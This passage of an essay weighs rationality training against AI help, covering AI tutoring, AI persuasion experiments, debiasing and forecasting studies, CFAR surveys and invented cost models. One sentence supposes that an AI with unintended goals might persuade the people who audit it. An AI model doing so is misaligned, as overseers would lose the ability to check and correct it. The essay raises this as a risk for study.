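| 0.20 | The AI helped them but taught them nothing beyond ordinary practice |
| 0.25 | They missed the practice that the others got |

The trainees' scores during the year would be the same in all three cases, so an employer who looked only at those scores would have no warning of the third case.

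The planning experiments suggest which kinds of help teach. Players who were told only which move they should have made did no better afterwards than players who received no feedback. A chatbot that supplies an answer without the method gives much the same kind of help. In another experiment, Callaway and colleagues separately tested the two parts of the tutor's feedback, which were a demonstration of what the best strategy would have done and a waiting penalty. Neither had a significant effect by itself. Students improved only when they got both, perhaps because the penalty gave them a reason to attend to the correction. This is a problem for commercial assistants, because few customers would accept a 42-second wait as a penalty for not thinking first.

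Besides failing to teach, AI help can weaken skills people already have, because someone who always asks the AI first stops practising. How much this matters depends on the skill. Hardly anyone needs to extract square roots by hand, since calculators are cheap and almost never wrong. But an analyst who can no longer tell whether a forecast is plausible has lost the skill she needs to notice the AI's mistakes.

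### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists have thought that people believe conspiracy theories because the beliefs satisfy a need, such as feeling in control or belonging to a group. If so, facts should have little effect on these beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to change them had failed because the rebuttals were too general. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and each has different evidence for it, so a standard rebuttal may never address the points that persuaded them.

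Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo received this description and instructions to change the person's mind. The two then exchanged three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

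In the original analysis of the first study, belief fell by 21% in the treatment group and by 1% in the control group. More than a quarter of the treated participants ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. The effect was smaller among people who considered the theory very important to their worldview, but it persisted even among those who rated the theory most important. Belief in conspiracy theories that the AI had not discussed also fell slightly.

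In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published corrected data that reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The main results stayed the same, with belief falling by about 20% and the effect still there two months later. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, who include all three of the original researchers, report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that short conversations also work on antisemitic theories.

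This is encouraging evidence about human rationality. A person who gives up a false belief after seeing good evidence against it is being epistemically rational, and far more people did so than theories based on psychological needs would predict. The result also suggests that some apparent motivated reasoning is really due to a lack of relevant evidence. But the experiment changed participants' beliefs without teaching them a method of reasoning. A participant who stopped believing that the moon landings were faked might be just as easily misled by the next video she watched.

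The AI's truthfulness mattered a great deal. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a science news page, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives their average shift towards the persuader's position, relative to that of participants who had chatted about something non-political.

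| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
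| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 12.9 |

The experts had good reasons to try hard, including a top prize of £1,000, and the debaters had helped to choose the issues. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments reliably did better than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

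The coaching is especially relevant to rationality training because it was a serious attempt to learn from an AI. Debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but they became only 1 point more persuasive, a difference that could easily be chance.

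The debaters could not copy the AI's speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while they wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

The AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6p over the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3p.

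Most of these effects faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and few people would spend 15 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot outside an experiment. A single conversation may therefore matter much less than how often people have such conversations.

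### Why the same power can correct or mislead

Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the number of claims persuades people, whether or not the claims are true.

Participants were very poor at telling true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

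This explains how AI can use the same ability to talk people out of conspiracy theories or into them. Costello and colleagues told their AI to argue against conspiracy theories, and nearly everything it said was accurate. An AI told to promote conspiracy theories could use the same fluency and speed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. In their own experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

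A careful listener can protect herself to some extent by asking what a long list of arguments really shows. Suppose an AI gives her 20 points in favour of a new airport. In Bayes' rule, the strength of this evidence is the ratio

P(20 points | the airport is a good idea) ÷ P(20 points | the airport is a bad idea)

If the AI could have found 20 points for either side, both probabilities are close to 1 and so is their ratio, so the length of the list should not change her opinion. The individual points may still be good evidence, but only if she can find out whether they are true and what the AI has left out.

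She could check a few of the AI's claims. If a fifth of them are false and she checks three at random, she has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of catching at least one false claim. Checking ten raises the chance to 89%. But an AI that produces 37 claims in fifteen minutes can easily make them faster than she can check them. Hackenburg and colleagues think accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy these systems.

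Those people may not want accuracy, or may fail to achieve it. A company that controls the most persuasive models could decide which positions they argue for. Persuasion could also undermine AI safety, because an AI with goals its makers did not intend might persuade the people who audit it.

### Whether to train with AI or without it

A donor who commented on CFAR's latest fundraiser argued that from 2026 onwards rationality will no longer be a purely human technique, and that people will make better decisions by combining their own thinking with AI. The donor had asked Claude to make adjustable timelines for working backwards from a goal, which is close to what the spider game teaches. They also recommended AI for Fermi estimates (rough calculations built from a few sensible guesses). They mentioned experiments with AI as a mediator between people who disagree, which is similar to double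 crux. They had not found AI very effective for Focusing.

The weak transfer in the planning experiments supports this proposal. If skills transfer best to tasks similar to the ones people practised, and most people will soon make their important decisions with an AI available, then a course that bans AI prepares them for the wrong task. Engelbart would have agreed, since he saw training as the way people learn to use their other tools.

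The opposite conclusion is that unaided judgement now matters more, because somebody has to judge the AI. Licklider gave people that job in 1960. They may do it badly, since participants in the persuasion experiments could not tell from a conversation which partners were giving them false information. This makes better judgement more valuable, but it doesn't show that a course can teach it. The experiments included coaching for debaters on how to persuade, but none for listeners on how to resist.

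I think the second argument is right about the need, but "unaided" is too strict. An auditor may use a calculator, as long as she doesn't take all her figures from the firm she is auditing. Similarly, someone checking an AI can use published statistics, a colleague or another AI, though two models trained on much the same text may share a mistake. The checker needs a source of evidence that the AI being checked doesn't control, and enough knowledge to recognise when to consult it.

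A course could train students to judge when to rely on an AI's forecasts. A student would write down her own forecast before asking the AI, so that its answer could not influence hers. She would then record the AI's forecast and her final one, and score all three when the result was known. After a hundred questions, she would know whether her changes to the AI's forecasts usually improved them, and on which subjects. After warning students at the start of the course, the instructor could sometimes substitute a biased assistant, like the one Schoenegger and colleagues built, and count how many students noticed.

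The donor's comment distinguishes between AI helping with real thinking and AI only feeding the user's delusions, and suggests that telling them apart may need something like taste. For forecasts, a record of scores can help a lot in telling them apart. Scores help much less with choosing goals or deciding which questions to ask, because those choices may never be scored.

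## Whether better reasoning is worth pursuing if advanced AI never arrives

Suppose, as a thought experiment, that nobody ever builds AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Rationality training could then do no good or harm through advanced AI, so only its effects on students and the people their decisions affect would matter. The case for training would depend on whether courses change how people reason and whether that change is worth the cost.

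### Whether training works

People often reason well only in the subject where they learned to do it. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident on general knowledge questions. Doctors, like their patients, choose differently between the same treatments when they see death rates instead of survival rates. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues give these examples in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015) to explain why many psychologists had given up on training and turned to changing incentives or the way choices are presented.

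They then tested whether a single session could do better. In each of two experiments, they randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. The video and the game each explained three biases and how to avoid them. In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and has to make judgements that are easy to get wrong. After each level, experts explain the biases, and the player sees how biased her answers were and gets practice problems.

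The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than one's peers) and the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character when their circumstances explain it better. The second covered anchoring, judging how likely something is by how typical it looks, and assuming that other people think and feel as one does. Participants took a test before the session, another straight after it and a third online 8 or 12 weeks later. The laboratory sessions produced results for 243 people in the first experiment and 238 in the second, of whom 196 and 192 also completed the online test.

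| Training | Fall in bias straight after | Fall in bias 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

Morewedge and colleagues compared the game with the video, but not with an untrained group. Some of the improvement could therefore come from participants taking three similar tests or guessing what the researchers hoped to see. The game's advantage over the video is better supported, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. The first game also reduced kinds of confirmation bias that it hadn't covered, which is an encouraging sign of transfer.

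Knowing about biases was different from avoiding them. Straight after the first experiment, people who had watched the video scored 69 out of 100 at recognising biases and telling them apart, compared with 59 for people who had played the game. But the players had become much less biased than the viewers. An instructor who compared the two by testing students on definitions could easily choose the video, even though it reduced bias less.

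In all these tests, people knew that the subject was bias. The usual objection to such training is that people don't apply it in ordinary life, where nothing reminds them to. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested this objection with graduate business students in Paris. The school offered the first game as free training in managerial decisions, and students signed up for sessions spread over 20 days. They also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary classes, under different teachers, and nobody had announced the case or connected it with the game.

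The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after a launch in cold weather. Each student ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day, when an engine failure would be very expensive. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, with no clear pattern by itself. Another showed the temperatures of the races without a failure. Only someone who compared the two would see that an engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. A student who already wanted to race might stop at the first graph.

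Of the 108 students who had not yet trained, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The journal's abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* describes this as a 19% reduction, which matches the percentages, though some copies of the paper give 29%. Training changed the decision of roughly one student in seven, and most trained students still made the wrong choice.

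The students' own timetables, rather than random assignment, determined who trained first. More careful students might have signed up for earlier sessions, and the trained group did score slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues still found the effect after adjusting for that score, grades and work experience. It also remained among the 94 students who played the game within three days before or after the case, who were probably more alike. Of these, 48% of the trained students raced, compared with 72.7% of the untrained.

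The experiment is less informative about how long the benefit lasts. Among the 57 students who had trained about six or seven weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race. That is 9 percentage points better than the untrained students, but in a group this small the difference could easily be due to chance. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, an article about the research, acknowledges that the findings come from a single field experiment and that other researchers need to repeat it in other settings.

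### An hour of forecasting training

The best-designed test of training came from forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a university team, recruited volunteers to forecast political and economic events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The team randomly assigned each volunteer to receive training or no training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the training took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of the four years.

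These percentages refer to the Brier score. For example, a 10% improvement would take an untrained forecaster's average from 0.20 to 0.18, where always saying 50% scores 0.25. That is about the difference between giving 55% and giving 58% to something that then happens. The gain per question is small, but it is cheap, and an agency that makes thousands of forecasts would get it, on average, on each one.

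Each year's comparison covered between about 210 and 400 people who had each forecast more than 30 questions. The trained group was still ahead at the end of each nine-month tournament, so the training did more than make people briefly more careful. But because the comparison left out people who made few forecasts, the results apply only to volunteers with some persistence. Most were men, and about two-thirds had some graduate education.

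The lesson covered several principles, and the one most closely linked to accuracy was to start from comparison classes. A forecaster predicting whether a president will leave office by June should first find out how often presidents leave office in a period of that length, then consider what is special about this one. In the last year, the trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Those who ticked comparison classes did better, while a separate set of lessons on political science showed no such benefit. However, the forecasters chose when to use each principle, so this doesn't prove that comparison classes caused the improvement.

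In *Better forecasting*, Collins is sceptical about debiasing courses in general but calls this training a rare exception. The training may have worked because the tournament tested people on the same kind of task it had taught. Chang and colleagues did not test whether it also improved other kinds of decisions, such as choosing a mortgage.

Training was also only part of the reason the project won. According to *Forecasting Tournaments*, an article on the contest, the project put forecasters into teams and prediction markets that rewarded rigorous thinking, gathered the best of them into elite groups, and used better formulas to combine individual forecasts. An organisation that wants accurate forecasts can do all of these things, and some of them don't require anyone to reason better.

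### A year after a CFAR workshop

CFAR's four-day workshops had a broader purpose than a game or a forecasting lesson, so their effects are harder to measure. In *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015), CFAR surveyed people who attended between February 2014 and April 2015, about a week before their workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. The table gives some of the changes, measured in standard deviations. An increase of 0.3 would move an average participant to the 62nd percentile of the group.

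| Measure | Change after about a year |
|---|---|
| Good habits in planning and finishing projects | +0.45 |
| Feeling that emotions help more than they hinder | +0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | +0.36 |
| Happiness | +0.19 |
| Satisfaction with life as a whole | +0.17 |
| Income | +0.05, not statistically reliable |
| Hours of productive work | −0.10, not statistically reliable |

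The survey also included questions on four reasoning errors and found no significant change in any of them. That is disappointing for a rationality course, but the test was weak. To keep people from remembering the questions, CFAR gave each one to half the group before the workshop and to the other half a year later. For three of the errors, participants as a whole showed no clear bias to reduce. The fourth was tested with a logic puzzle, which 34% answered correctly before the workshop and 43% after, a difference that could be due to chance.

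Because the study had no control group, it can't show whether participants would have improved without attending. Keys offered some evidence that they would not have. Happiness doesn't usually rise during people's twenties, and conscientiousness rises by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, whereas these participants gained 0.24. If they had been improving steadily anyway, those who answered the second survey later would have improved more than those who answered it sooner, but they had not.

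This evidence makes steady improvement an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a single change. Someone might sign up for a workshop the month she decides to leave a job she hates, and feel better a year later because of the new job. Keys considered a version of this problem and asked CFAR's staff whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives. The staff leaned slightly towards a high point, which would mean the study had underestimated the benefit, but they had little way of knowing.

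The largest changes deserve the most caution because, as Keys pointed out, a workshop that teaches people to plan for obstacles also teaches them that they ought to say they do. He was collecting reports from participants' friends, who would have less reason to give the approved answer. He also counted every result of attending as an effect of the workshop, including new friends and a new self-image. That is reasonable for deciding whether to attend, but it doesn't show that learning to reason better made anyone happier, since people can also make friends at events that don't teach reasoning.

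Like CFAR's small randomised trial in 2012, the later study found that people became slightly more emotionally stable and slightly more confident of solving problems. CFAR decided against a larger trial because it would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then make them wait a year. Ten years later, its home page still gave the 0.17 rise in life satisfaction, among reviews from former participants (CFAR, 2025).

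### Whether better decisions make better lives

Even if a course clearly improves reasoning, students might gain little from it. Raemon observes that people often succeed by copying their neighbours and working hard, which suggests that many of them already get most of the benefit of good reasoning without studying it. Others know what they should do but don't do it, and thinking more carefully about probabilities won't make them act.

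Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007), in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, looked for a link between how well people reason and how their lives go. They combined participants' results on seven sets of hypothetical decisions into one score for decision-making competence, the ability to make decisions that follow the principles of rational choice. They also asked participants which of a long list of bad outcomes had happened to them. *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, a later analysis of the list, describes the items as possible results of poor decisions, including serious ones such as bankruptcy.

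People who scored higher on a test of decision-making competence reported fewer bad outcomes. The correlation was 0.29, according to *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, a summary of the test from the UBC Sauder business school. If both measures follow a normal curve, about 59% of people with above-average competence would also have above-average outcomes, compared with 41% of those with below-average competence. The link therefore matters, but many people do better or worse than their competence would predict.

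Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that the link between decision-making competence and better life outcomes remained when they controlled for cognitive ability, demographic differences and people's usual style of making decisions. So intelligence and a comfortable background don't fully explain the link. But competence and better outcomes could still go together for several other reasons, without good reasoning improving anyone's life.

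Bankruptcy could lower people's test scores, rather than poor reasoning leading to bankruptcy. A man who has just lost his house may do badly on a test of hypothetical choices because he is worried and hasn't slept. If so, a reasoning course taken years earlier would not have prevented the bankruptcy.

Something else could also affect both. *Decision-Making Competence* (2020), a review by the same three researchers, suggests that the test may measure motivation, emotional control and experience as well as intelligence. A patient woman will probably take more care over the test, and is also less likely to buy a car she can't afford. If patience explains both, teaching her the principles of rational choice would improve her score but barely change her finances.

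People also reported their own histories, so someone who would rather not think about past failures might leave them out. It is less obvious why such people would also score well on the decisions.

*Negative decision outcomes are more common* cites a 2012 study by Jacobson and colleagues in which teaching high-school students about decisions improved their competence. The next step would be to teach this in randomly chosen schools and compare their former pupils' debts and jobs at 30 with those of pupils from other schools. Until that is done, the correlation of 0.29 is best treated as a high estimate of what training could achieve, because a course that raised competence would change only some of the things that make competent people's lives go better.

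### True belief for its own sake

A person may want to know the truth even when it can't help her. Suppose a woman of 85 has always believed that her father died rescuing a child from a river, but her brother has a letter showing that their father left the family and lived another 20 years in Canada. None of the decisions she has left to make depend on this. Many people in her place would still want to read the letter, and would feel that there was something wrong with a life spent believing the story, however pleasant it was.

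If true belief has value of this kind, rationality training could be worthwhile for someone even without improving her income, health or happiness, simply because she would see her own motives and the world a little more accurately.

The best objection is that most truths aren't worth having. Nobody's life is better for knowing how many e's appear in yesterday's newspaper. The letter from Canada is different because the woman cares about her father. But then true belief seems valuable because she wants it, just as a garden is valuable to someone who likes gardens. Someone who doesn't care about the truth on some subject would lose nothing by being wrong about it, as long as the mistake had no bad effects.

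This objection limits the argument but doesn't defeat it. Many people care whether their important beliefs are true, so training can give them something they want, with or without AI. The argument gives people who don't care no reason to enrol. At most, a course can make students more willing to look at evidence and better at judging whether it is genuine, but it doesn't supply the evidence itself.

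In the racing case experiment, trained students were slightly less confident in their decisions than untrained ones, even after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for which decision they had made. More than half of each group chose wrongly, so the lower confidence was probably more accurate. Someone who wants to know how likely she is to be right might count that as a benefit even if she still got the answer wrong.

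### What society could gain

Good reasoning often benefits people who never took a course in it. In 2005 a commission reported to the American president on why intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It found that some analysts held their assumptions so firmly that they disregarded contrary evidence. The American intelligence community later funded both the debiasing games and the forecasting tournaments. If an hour's training could reduce the chance of one such error even slightly, it would save far more than it cost.

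Good reasoning could also reduce catastrophic risks that have nothing to do with advanced AI. Suppose an officer watches for nuclear missiles, and the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The alarm sounds on 99% of days with an attack and on 1 in 1,000 days without one. If it sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 1%, for the same reason that most positive tests for a rare disease are wrong. An officer who neglects the base rate may report that an attack is almost certain.

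A biologist who asks before she starts what would prove her theory wrong may avoid spending three years on a mistake. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a page about the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes how the organization worked with developers on a calibration game to train its staff. The staff decide where to spend other people's money, so any improvement in their judgement would mostly benefit others.

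However, it is often easier to prevent errors by changing the situation in which people decide than by training them. In the nuclear example, the government could install a second warning system that fails independently of the first. If only one alarm sounds, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 10,000, and the officer doesn't need to be very good at probability. Similarly, journals can ask scientists to register their methods before collecting data, which makes it harder for them to fool themselves whether or not they have taken a course.

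Morewedge and colleagues give several examples of this approach. In one, British tax officials added a true sentence to their late notices saying that most people pay on time, and collected 86% of the money owed, compared with 57% the year before. The two years may have differed in other ways, but few training courses have reported a similar gain. Training also doesn't remove the motives behind some errors. Kahan and colleagues argued that a citizen may have more to lose from disagreeing with her friends about guns than from being wrong about them.

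Changing the situation also has limits, because each change usually fixes only one kind of decision. The sentence in the tax letter won't help anyone choose a pension. Somebody also has to notice the problem, think of the second alarm and judge whether it works, using their own reasoning. This supports training the relatively few people who design institutions or handle new kinds of decisions, but it is a weaker argument for training everyone.

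### An example with invented numbers

Expected value shows how these benefits combine with possible effects on AI. All the figures in this example are invented, and they include benefits and harms to other people as well as to the student. The net value of training one person is

V = (1 − q) × B − C + A

Here B is the direct benefit of better reasoning to the student and to others, C is the cost of the course plus the value of her time, and A is the average effect of training one more person on how advanced AI turns out. Finally, q is the chance that advanced AI arrives before anyone can collect the direct benefit. For simplicity, we assume the benefit is then lost completely. If advanced AI never arrives, q and A are both zero and the formula becomes B − C.

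Now compare three workshops that each cost £5,000 per student. In the last column, q is 20%.

| Workshop | Direct benefit (B) | Effect on AI outcomes (A) | Net value if advanced AI never arrives | Net value if it may arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, with no effect on AI | £8,000 | £0 | +£3,000 | +£1,400 |
| Less useful, but good for AI safety | £3,000 | +£4,000 | −£2,000 | +£1,400 |
| Useful, but bad for AI safety | £8,000 | −£4,000 | +£3,000 | −£2,600 |

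The first workshop pays for itself without any argument about AI. The second has the same value as the first if advanced AI may arrive, but only because of its effect on AI safety. Without that effect, it wastes £2,000 per student. The third teaches the same skills as the first, and a college that ignored AI would run it, but it does more harm than good if, for instance, enough of its graduates go on to speed up dangerous work.

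These differences also affect who should pay. In the second workshop, nearly all the benefit to AI safety goes to the rest of the world, so a student who cares mainly about her own life should refuse to pay £5,000 for it. A donor concerned about AI might reasonably pay for her. CFAR was in roughly this position for years. It now asks guests to judge its workshops by results they can see, so it is in effect betting that its courses are more like the first workshop.

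The effect on AI is by far the hardest number to estimate, because a class of 30 is too small to show whether one student in 1,000 or one in 10,000 will do work that makes AI safer. The £4,000 figure could mean that one in 1,000 does, and that this work is worth £4 million to the world. If the right proportion is one in 10,000, the effect is worth only £400 per student, and the second workshop loses £2,200 even when advanced AI may arrive.

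Following former students for years doesn't fully solve the problem. CFAR (2017) tried this with a survey and interviews, and described how hard it was to guess what its alumni would have done without CFAR. By contrast, a randomised trial with a few hundred students could give a reasonable estimate of many direct benefits within a year or two. A course justified by its direct benefits is therefore much easier to check, and to close if it fails.

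### Quick training or years of schooling

The chance that advanced AI arrives first also affects which kind of training to choose. With the figures above, the first workshop is not worthwhile if that chance exceeds 37.5%, because the expected benefit then falls below £5,000. Training that produces benefits quickly is less exposed to this risk than training that takes years.

Suppose a one-hour course for adults costs £40 and is worth £30 a year for five years, after which people have forgotten it. A school programme for eight-year-olds costs £300 a year for ten years, and each pupil gains £500 a year for 40 years from age 18. These figures are also invented, and all benefits and school costs stop if advanced AI arrives. For simplicity, a future pound counts as much as a pound today.

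| Advanced AI arrives | Net value of the one-hour course | Net value of ten years of lessons |
|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | +£110 | −£1,500 |
| In 15 years | +£110 | −£500 |
| Never | +£110 | +£17,000 |

If advanced AI never arrives, the school programme is clearly better. It returns a net £5.67 for each pound spent, compared with £2.75 for the short course. If AI arrives in five years, the children will not have finished their lessons, and the money spent on them will have produced none of the benefits counted in these figures.

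Someone who is unsure when AI will arrive doesn't have to give up on lessons in schools. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that it comes in five years and a 10% chance that it never comes, the lessons still have an expected value of £350 per child, because their benefit is so large if AI never comes. But they now return only about 21p for each pound she expects to spend, so if her budget is limited, she should pay for the short course first, as long as there are still adults who haven't taken it.

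The short course has the advantage if advanced AI ends the benefit of learning to reason. If people still have to decide what to ask AI for and whether to believe its answers, lessons in reasoning might remain useful after it arrives, or become more useful. A teacher who expects this has less reason to choose the short course.
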